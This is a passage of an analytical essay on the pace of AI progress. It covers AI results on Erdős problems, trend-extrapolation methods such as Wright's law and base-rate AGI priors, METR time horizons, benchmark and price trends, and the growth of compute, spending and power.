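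Announcements like this give no success rate, because companies rarely publish their failures. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were also obscure. In January, a team led by Google DeepMind solved four problems listed as open and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so some problems had been listed as open only because nobody had looked for a solution.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test that avoids both problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the main website on Erdős problems (not the economist Bloom who co-wrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*), chose 68 conjectures from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. Each AI model had one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

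OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. One of these was Erdős's first serious problem, from 1931, about sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra disproved the conjecture, which had been open for about 95 years. The cheaper of its two successful attempts cost $405 and took 27 hours.

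Astra's results also show diminishing returns. The two solutions in the main test cost about $10,000 each, including failed attempts. Across all the attempts, Adamczewski and Bloom spent over $220,000 for five solutions, or about $44,000 each. Some of that money went on solving the same problems again, which exaggerates the rise in cost per solution. But all 172 of their completed attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures failed.

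Others then solved more of the problems. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI, based on a newer model that isn't available to the public. An AI model seems to quickly solve the problems that are easy for it, and a better model can then solve more.

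That release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The release therefore contained about nine families of results for every hundred problems, although some of them claim only partial progress.

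Nobody has checked the whole collection. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026) and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Several mathematicians suspect that the model came up with some of the questions itself. If it did, no one had tried those questions before, so the answers are little evidence about whether it can solve problems that had defeated people.

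A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement in a Lean proof matches the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Of the 68 formal statements in the Erdős test, 50 came from an open library that Google DeepMind maintains, and Thomas Bloom reviewed the other 18, which his team generated. OpenAI's more famous claim is a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code itself contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The problem is also a poor example of one that was too hard for people, because human mathematicians were already close to a solution, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned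 nothing (so far)* (2026).

Even if a third of OpenAI's 372 families were wrong or trivial, about 250 would remain. Together with the solutions to the selected Erdős problems, they are strong evidence that many open questions in mathematics were hard for people but not inherently hard. These results don't show that mathematics has stopped getting harder, because no one has a measure of the level of mathematics from which to calculate r. An initial burst of results from AI is also no guide to how quickly it will produce more once it has solved the problems that are easy for it.

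### How far mathematics generalises

Mathematics suits AI better than most research does. A model can test an argument by reasoning alone, and a computer can easily check a finished proof, so no one has to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. According to Quanta Magazine, Erdős problems also come mostly from number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have been easier for language models than other branches. The problems have also already been posed. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their test measures solving problems, not finding them, and that finding the right question is often the harder part.

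In fields that depend on new facts about the world, better reasoning can help researchers choose experiments, but it can't replace the results. Astronomers before Galileo could not have deduced Jupiter's moons, however clever they were. Drug companies would still have to run human trials even if AI proposed much better drugs. I expect the mathematical results to carry over best to software and theoretical computer science, and least to medicine.

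AI research falls somewhere in between. A computer can score a new training method, much as it can check a proof, so a tireless searcher could work through many ideas that human researchers never had time to try. But scoring a method requires an experiment, and the experiments that matter most use a great deal of computing power.

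## How well past trends predict a technology's future

Extending a trend line produces a forecast that people can check, unlike most arguments about whether the easy discoveries are gone. Researchers have tested this method on dozens of technologies whose later history they already knew.

### Two rules for extending a trend

The simpler rule assumes a constant percentage change per year. Researchers call it a generalised Moore's law and mostly apply it to costs. If a product gets 10% cheaper each year, it costs 35% of its original price after ten years and 12% after twenty.

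The other rule is Wright's law, which the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying the cost of building aeroplanes. It assumes a constant percentage change per doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made:

cost = cost of the first unit × *x*^(−*w*)

Here *x* is cumulative production and *w* sets how quickly costs fall. With *w* = 0.32, each doubling of *x* cuts the cost by 20%. Cumulative production is a proxy for the effort and experience put into the product, so *w* is related to the returns parameter r. Under Wright's law, costs stop falling when production stops, whereas under the first rule they keep falling over time regardless.

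In practice the two rules are hard to tell apart. Suppose cumulative production grows by 30% a year, doubling every 2.6 years. If each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs fall by a steady 8% a year, as the first rule would also predict. The two forecasts differ only when that growth speeds up or slows down.

### Testing the rules on past data

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six such rules on 62 technologies, from beer to memory chips, each with 10 to 39 years of data. Nagy and colleagues used hindcasting, which means fitting each rule only to data from before some past year and comparing its forecast with what happened. Wright's law forecast most accurately, with the constant yearly rate close behind. Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so the two rules made nearly the same forecasts. One rule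 that combined them fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues dropped it.

Errors grew with the forecasting horizon under every rule. The square root of the logarithmic error rose by about 0.025 for each further year, so the error itself grew at an increasing rate. The forecast for electricity from home solar panels, based on data up to 2009, was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. Errors also differed far more between technologies than between rules. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), likewise found Wright's law only slightly better, and the two rules usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

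Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of the constant-rate rule should be. Their forecast starts from the latest cost and applies the average yearly change of recent years. If a technology's yearly changes vary randomly around a fixed trend, the typical error is proportional to

√(*h* + *h*²/*m*)

where *h* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The *h* term comes from random shocks, which add up because a lucky year moves the starting point for every later one. The *h*²/*m* term comes from having misjudged the trend, a mistake that the forecast repeats every year. The table gives the result as a multiple of the technology's typical yearly fluctuation.

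| Years ahead | Trend from 5 yearly changes | Trend from 30 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.8 |

They tested this with 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, each using only six years of data to forecast up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because years of fast progress tend to follow one another. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few of the records were long enough to test this.

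Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which trends would fail to continue, so the test makes extrapolation look somewhat more reliable than it is in practice. However, they report that removing various other data sets made little difference.

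They also found that technologies that improve quickly are harder to predict. Solar panels became about 10% cheaper each year on average, and a typical year departed from that trend by about 15%. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half each year, but a typical year departed from that trend by a factor of more than two. Measures of AI progress improve at least as fast as sequencing did, so forecasters should expect errors near the top of the historical range.

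Forecasts of clean energy costs have tended to be too cautious. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a comparison of expert judgement with both extrapolation rules on six energy technologies. All the methods tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred. Farmer and Lafond's trend for solar panels also implied too high a price for 2024, about $0.27 per watt, when panels sold for around $0.10. That is a large error, but it is within the 95% range their method gives.

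### How often progress jumps

An extrapolation can also fail suddenly. In the thousand years or so before 1945, explosives became four times as powerful per kilogram. The first nuclear weapons were more than two thousand times as powerful per kilogram as the best explosives before them.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies to inform forecasts about AI, looked for jumps like this and measured each one in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which a metric stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. That gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the invention arrived 95 years early. AI Impacts counts anything over ten years as a discontinuity, and a hundred years or more as a large one. The researchers also judged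 whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear break from a trend regular enough to extrapolate.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends and lists 88 discontinuities, 14 of which were both large and robust. Ten events caused those 14, including the first transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first intercontinental missile. About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity. The share for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities.

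Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, looks for what the largest jumps had in common. Two of the ten, the first non-stop Atlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile, occurred when a steadily improving technology crossed a threshold, though she leaves open how common this pattern is. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further every year after 1903, but they couldn't compete with ships for the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When that happened in 1919, the record crossing speed roughly quadrupled. The jump would have been much less surprising to someone who had plotted the range of aeroplanes instead of the record for crossing the ocean.

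Jumps were also more common in single features of a product, such as its size, than in measures of how well it did its job. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was around 400 years ahead of the trend, but it lost money for years. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a long letter would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were far more powerful per kilogram than earlier explosives, but they didn't clearly make explosive force cheaper. We should therefore expect fewer jumps in measures that customers pay for, though the sample is too small and selective to estimate how many fewer.

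The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and errors in recognising images, had no discontinuity. This is only limited reassurance, because the study measures jumps in years of progress, so a fast trend can make a very large jump without it counting as a discontinuity. If a measure doubles every seven months, ten years of progress multiplies it by more than 100,000. An AI system could be fifty times better than its predecessor on that measure and be only about three years ahead of the trend.

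### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that the rate of technological progress grows exponentially, because each generation of technology helps to build the next. He estimated that the overall rate doubles every decade. If so, the 21st century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, with 20 years' worth in the first decade, 40 in the second and 10,240 in the tenth.

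His best evidence is computing. He calculated that the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and every year by 2000. Later work supports this long-run acceleration. Farmer and Lafond cite two studies that found faster-than-exponential improvement in computers, and they suggest that a constant rate of improvement may be a reasonable approximation only over periods of 50 years or less.

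Since Kurzweil wrote, however, hardware has fallen behind his curve. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, by about 2023. Nvidia's leading consumer graphics card at the time cost $1,600 and performed about 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second at ordinary 32-bit precision. That is about 1/400 of the performance per dollar he expected, or about 1/50 using less precise 8-bit calculations. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar for AI chips now doubles every 1.7 years, so the doubling time has lengthened, whereas he expected it to keep shrinking.

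Progress in other technologies has accelerated and then stalled. The record for flight speed rose by about 16 miles per hour each year until 1956 and then by 129 miles per hour each year, according to AI Impacts, but the record set in 1976 still stands. The size of the Royal Navy's largest ships followed a curve in which each doubling took less time than the last. That curve would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Instead, as far as Grace could tell, nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

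Acceleration in the historical record mostly comes in bursts. Of the 38 trends, 15 had at least one sharp change of pace, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, rose by 0.4 degrees a year until a new family of materials appeared in 1986, and by 5.7 degrees a year after that. A forecaster who sees a jump should therefore seriously consider that the old rate may no longer apply. But bursts can also end. The Egyptians raised the height of the tallest building more than tenfold in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years. The record supports Kurzweil's claim that rates of progress can rise, but not a law that they keep rising.

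### Forecasting from a base rate

Extrapolating a trend requires a quantity that changes over time, but some forecasts concern an event that has either happened or not, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what someone should expect if they knew only how long researchers had been trying to build it, how much effort they had put in, and that they had not yet succeeded.

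The simplest answer applies Laplace's rule of succession, the 1/(*n* + 2) formula from the first section, with *n* as the number of years without success. The rule assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of success, and that all values of that chance are equally likely at the start. AI research began as a field in 1956, so if today's systems still fall short of AGI, it has had 70 years without success. The chance of success in the next year is then 1/72. Each further year without success lowers the yearly chance, to 1/73, then 1/74 and so on, which gives about a 12% chance of AGI within ten years.

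Davidson rejects this version because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within the first ten. The results also depend on the length of a trial, and with one-month trials the chance for the first ten years would have been 99%. He therefore replaces the initial 50% with 1/300 in his central case. He bases this figure loosely on how long other ambitious scientific goals took, how rarely inventions transform society, and how often mathematicians settle well-known conjectures (about 1 in 170 per year). He calls all these arguments fairly weak. With an initial chance of 1/*N*, the chance after *n* failures becomes 1/(*N* + *n*), so Laplace's rule is the case where *N* = 2.

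The table applies both versions to the end of 2026, using starting dates that Davidson considers. Computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable around 2000, Davidson dates the first digital computer to 1945, and philosophers began trying to reduce reasoning to symbols around 1650.

| Start of the effort | Failed years | Laplace: next year | Laplace: ten years | Starting from 1/300: next year | Starting from 1/300: ten years |
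|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 26 | 1/28 | 27% | 1/326 | 3.0% |
| 1956 | 70 | 1/72 | 12% | 1/370 | 2.6% |
| 1945 | 81 | 1/83 | 11% | 1/381 | 2.6% |
| 1650 | 376 | 1/378 | 2.6% | 1/676 | 1.5% |

Under Laplace's rule, the choice of starting date changes the estimated chance of AGI within ten years by a factor of ten. It matters much less under Davidson's version, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from 70 years of failure to build it. The failure so far is therefore a poor reason for confidence that AGI is far away, and most of the scepticism has to come from the initial estimate.

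Counting each year as one trial gives 1960, when a handful of people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026. Davidson instead counts a trial each time the total research effort to date grows by a fixed percentage. Suppose the total has grown by 10% a year since 1956, and each 10% increase is one trial. There have then been 70 trials, the same number as when counting years. But if the total grows by 33% a year over the next decade, each year contains three trials instead of one. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of about 30% over ten years instead of 12%, and the version starting from 1/300 gives 7.5% instead of 2.6%.

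Davidson's own 2021 results show the same effect. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted the work of researchers and 15% when he counted the computing power used to develop AI systems. Combining these and allowing for the possibility that AGI can't be built, he arrived at 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

By design, the method does not account for how close existing systems are to AGI. In 2021, Davidson thought this made its near-term probabilities of AGI too high, since the best systems of the time were far from AGI. Today it probably makes them too low, because AI has settled conjectures that had defeated mathematicians for decades and the method gives no weight to such progress. Base rates are a reasonable starting point when little else is known, but forecasters now have much more evidence about AI.

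### How forecasts of AI have turned out

METR's 2025 paper on time horizons is the clearest case of extrapolating an AI trend. It found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and estimated a horizon of about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The trend implied a horizon of about 3.3 hours a year later. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which is 3.7 times the predicted horizon. In January 2026, METR estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was about three months, and later estimates are closer to four.

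This miss was large but not extraordinary. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improve faster also have larger yearly fluctuations. Extending that relationship to a trend as fast as METR's is a stretch, but it suggests a typical error of about 2.5-fold after one year. Opus 4.6 arrived about 13 months early, far less than the ten years that AI Impacts counts as a discontinuity.

This forecast error also goes against Farmer and Lafond's finding that longer records give better forecasts. METR had noticed in 2025 that models released since 2024 were improving faster, with the horizon doubling about every four months. A forecast based only on those models would have been 8 hours, much closer to the actual result. Longer records give better forecasts while the underlying rate stays the same, but here it had changed.

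Panels of forecasters have also mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, about several AI milestones. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced in July 2025 that their systems had reached that level. Both groups also underestimated scores on three standard tests of AI, and the superforecasters were again less accurate. Expecting little change makes forecasts more accurate on most questions, but it seems to have made these less accurate.

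AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish in machine learning. In 2016, their median forecast was that AI would be able to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, which it could do by 2023. They were too optimistic about some physical tasks, expecting robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff by about 2022. In the 2022 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2060. A year later, that date was 2047. It is too early to check either forecast, but a 13-year shift in one year suggests that such answers deserve little weight.

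AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. It describes AI taking over AI research and becoming better than the best humans at every cognitive task by December 2027. In early 2026, its authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. If everything in the scenario took proportionally longer, AI would surpass the best humans at every cognitive task in about the spring of 2029.

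The grade covers only the early part of the scenario, when AI was still contributing little to its own development. The rest depends on how much AI research speeds up once AI does most of it. The scenario's authors were far less sure of that than its monthly dates suggest. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* gives a range of June 2027 to beyond 2100 for the last milestone.

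## How fast AI has advanced and what it has cost

AI progress sped up in 2024, which is one reason forecasts have been wrong. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI later estimated a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and only 6 for models that don't reason at length before answering. OpenAI tracks its own version of the index and puts the rate since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year, the Russian site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

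The trend is more certain than any single score. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the score of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, runs from 159 to 166, and the best score takes more than five months to rise seven points. A model's overall score can also hide large differences between subjects. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

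METR's time horizons, which it estimates by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures, have wider margins of error. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, was 14.5 hours at a 50% success rate, with a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours. METR later corrected a mistake in its method, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the model's time horizon at an 80% success rate was only about one hour, on or slightly below the earlier trend. Some of the jump at 50% may therefore be noise.

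By May 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. METR published new results in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account of the figures, which is that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold under the seven-month doubling time that METR estimated in 2025.

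Performance on real work is lower. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of its researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that METR's horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening.

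Naam is right about the level, but OpenAI's figures show rapid progress. In March, its agents completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. They now do better than that on tasks twice as long, so the length they can handle at a given success rate has more than doubled in well under a year. This evidence is rough because, as OpenAI warns, its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents.

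AI scores on difficult benchmarks have also risen quickly. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. Fable 5 scored 88% in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, though on a version from which Epoch AI had removed faulty problems. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without instructions, the best model scored 0.5% at the benchmark's release in March 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with supporting software designed by OpenAI and 62.7% with the standard software. Even the lower score, which is the fairer comparison with March, is a large gain.

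### AI beside chips, sequencing and rockets

Unlike the ECI, prices give a percentage rate of change that can be compared with other technologies. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price at which an AI model could reach a given benchmark score fell 13-fold a year. In early 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents.

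The table converts each rate into the time it took for the technology to become twice as good, or half as expensive.

| Technology | Measure | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Price of a fixed benchmark score | 3 months |
| AI | METR time horizon | 3.6 months |
| DNA sequencing, 2001–2022 | Cost per genome | 14 months |
| AI chips since 2023 | Performance per dollar | 20 months |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Transistor density | 24 months |
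| Space launch, 2000–2018 | Cost per kilogram | 6 to 7 years |

The launch figure compares the average cost before 2000 with Falcon 9's price in 2018.

The comparison is loose, partly because the periods differ so much. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measures AI prices since 2023, and Epoch AI extends the trend back to 2021 with coarser evidence. Chips kept up their pace for more than forty years. DNA sequencing had a burst between 2007 and 2011, when its cost halved about every five and a half months. AI prices have fallen less than twice as fast as sequencing costs did in those years. Tom's Hardware points out in *The price of AI is crashing* that Epoch AI's series for computing ends in 2001 and its series for electricity in 1973.

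The price of a given test score falls by 66% a quarter when that score is new and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Companies can also train models specifically for popular tests. This would lower the price of a test score more than the price of useful work, whereas a genome is the same product at any price.

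### What has gone into it

New AI capabilities are getting more expensive, even as the price of existing ones falls. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) finds that much of the recent progress on difficult benchmarks required more expensive models.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train GPT-3 in 2020 and about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4 in 2025. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the computation used in training grew a little over fourfold a year. Most of that growth came from higher spending, and the rest came from better chips. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the cost of training the most advanced language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

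| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | 4 to 5 times |
| Cost of the largest training runs | 3.5 times |
| Electrical power for the largest training runs | 2.2 to 2.9 times |
| Staff at OpenAI, late 2023 to mid-2025 | about 2.3 times |
| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 1.8 times |

The last row is based on a Financial Times count, in which the four companies spent $410 billion in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and the chips inside them. The power figures come from a 2025 study by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, which estimated that the largest training runs used 100 to 150 megawatts. By September 2026, the largest AI data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, could draw about 946 megawatts, nearly the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI had about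 770 employees in November 2023 and more than 3,000 by mid-2025, though many of them don't do research.

AI agents are also becoming a research input. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day at the company's public prices, up from $1,500 in September. At the October rate, that would come to about $600,000 over a working year.

### Scaling laws

AI companies were willing to raise spending this fast partly because they could predict what they would get for it. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to the computation, data and size used in training. Here "error" means how badly the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in text it has not seen. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that

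error ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

where *C* is the computation used in training, as long as developers also increase the model's size and data to match. Ten times the computation multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the error takes 2²⁰ times the computation, which is about a million. At 4.5-fold growth a year, that would take a little over nine years.

Part of the reason for this slow improvement is that no model can predict text perfectly, since a writer could often have chosen several different words. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) allowed for this by fitting a curve with a floor:

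error = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* is the number of words and word pieces in its training data. The floor of 1.69 would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. For Chinchilla, the model trained to test the curve, the formula gives a total of about 1.94, of which only 0.25 could still be removed. Using ten times as much computation, split well between size and data, would cut the total by 4% but the removable part by 30%. "Halving the error takes a million times the computation" therefore poorly describes how far models are from the best possible prediction. A later reanalysis by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) corrected the fit and found a slightly faster improvement.

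### Why small falls in error can matter a lot

A small fall in a model's average error can reflect a large gain in ability, because the average covers all words and most words are easy or unimportant. Suppose one word on a 1,000-word page gives the answer to a difficult problem, and a new model improves on the old one only on that word. If the average error falls by a quarter of one percent, from 2.000 to 1.995, the error on that word falls by 5. Error is measured on a logarithmic scale, so the probability that the model gives to the right answer rises by a factor of *e*⁵, or about 148, for example from 0.5% to 74%.

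Small gains in reliability make a large difference on long tasks. If a task has 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, a model completes it 37% of the time. Cutting the risk per step to 0.1% raises that to 90%. In this simple model, halving the risk per step doubles the AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. If the risk falls at a constant percentage rate, the time horizon therefore grows exponentially. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, which would lengthen the horizon further.

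An older report from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, shows the danger of forecasting usefulness from computation alone. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. By extrapolation, a billion-dollar model would reach 80% and a trillion-dollar model only 90%. CSET added that people had already beaten those figures by using existing models more cleverly. In June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92% on HumanEval, a standard test of this kind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

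### Scaling reinforcement learning

Scaling laws for reinforcement learning are newer and less settled. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods. As they added computation, the share of problems a model solved followed an S-curve towards a ceiling. Some changes of method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model approach it faster. They could predict the later results of a 100,000 GPU-hour run well from its early part. The share can't exceed 100%, however, so some flattening was inevitable on any fixed set of problems.

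In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used charts that OpenAI published for its o1 reasoning model to compare two ways of using more computation to improve a model. He found that a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning improved scores about as much as letting the model think for 100 times as long. If this holds generally, reinforcement learning is an expensive way to improve a model. It can still be worth the money, because a company trains a model once but pays for longer thinking every time someone uses it.

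Companies could quickly increase the computation they used for reinforcement learning at first because they started with little. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a model's training computation, a company can increase it tenfold and raise the total by only 9%. Once it takes half, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, therefore predicted that progress would probably return to its pre-2024 pace in 2026 or 2027. The reasoning is sound, but METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

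### A weak argument from MMLU

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, thinks the slowdown began years ago. Yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on AI research, by his figures, rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. He infers from this that AI research has diminishing returns.

These figures would look much the same whatever was happening to AI, because MMLU scores can't exceed 100%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and DeepMind's Gopher scored 60% in 2021, a gain of 16.1 points. At that rate, scores would have reached 108% in 2024. So the yearly gains had to shrink, and because spending rose, the gain per dollar had to fall even faster.

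The decline disappears when progress is measured by the share of wrong answers removed. Going from 43.9% to 60% removes 29% of the wrong answers, and going from 88% to 91.6% removes 30%. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so even this measure becomes unreliable near the top.

El Louadi also charts AI's "observed" error from 2012 to 2025, which he calculated by putting the growth in training computation into Kaplan's scaling law. The chart shows no acceleration, but the calculation assumes that error depends only on computation, and always in the same way, so it could not have revealed AI speeding up its own progress.

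His conclusion may still be correct, since inputs to AI have grown enormously. Testing it requires a measure of progress on which scores can still rise. Yearly gains on the ECI, which Epoch AI keeps extending with harder tests, nearly doubled while those on MMLU shrank.

### How long the inputs can keep growing

The cost of training runs has grown faster than total investment in data centres, so training has taken up a growing share of that investment, which can't continue indefinitely. If the largest run used a twentieth of the investment, and the cost of the largest run kept rising 3.5-fold a year while investment grew 1.8-fold, the largest run would take up all the investment in about four and a half years.

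Total investment can't keep growing at this rate for long either. At 77% a year, the four companies' spending would rise from $725 billion in 2026 to about $7 trillion in 2030, or roughly 6% of today's world output. Revenue would have to grow enough to justify that spending, and so far it has grown quickly. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. He expects Anthropic's growth to be hard to sustain, because there aren't enough chips to serve so many new customers.

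A shortage of electricity takes longer to fix than a shortage of money. The study that measured the power used by training runs projected that the largest would need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. Companies can build a data centre in a year or two, but new transmission lines often take much longer. Many companies have turned to on-site gas turbines, but GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine manufacturers, said in December 2025 that it had sold its output through 2028. Splitting a training run between several sites would help because no single grid would have to supply all the power.

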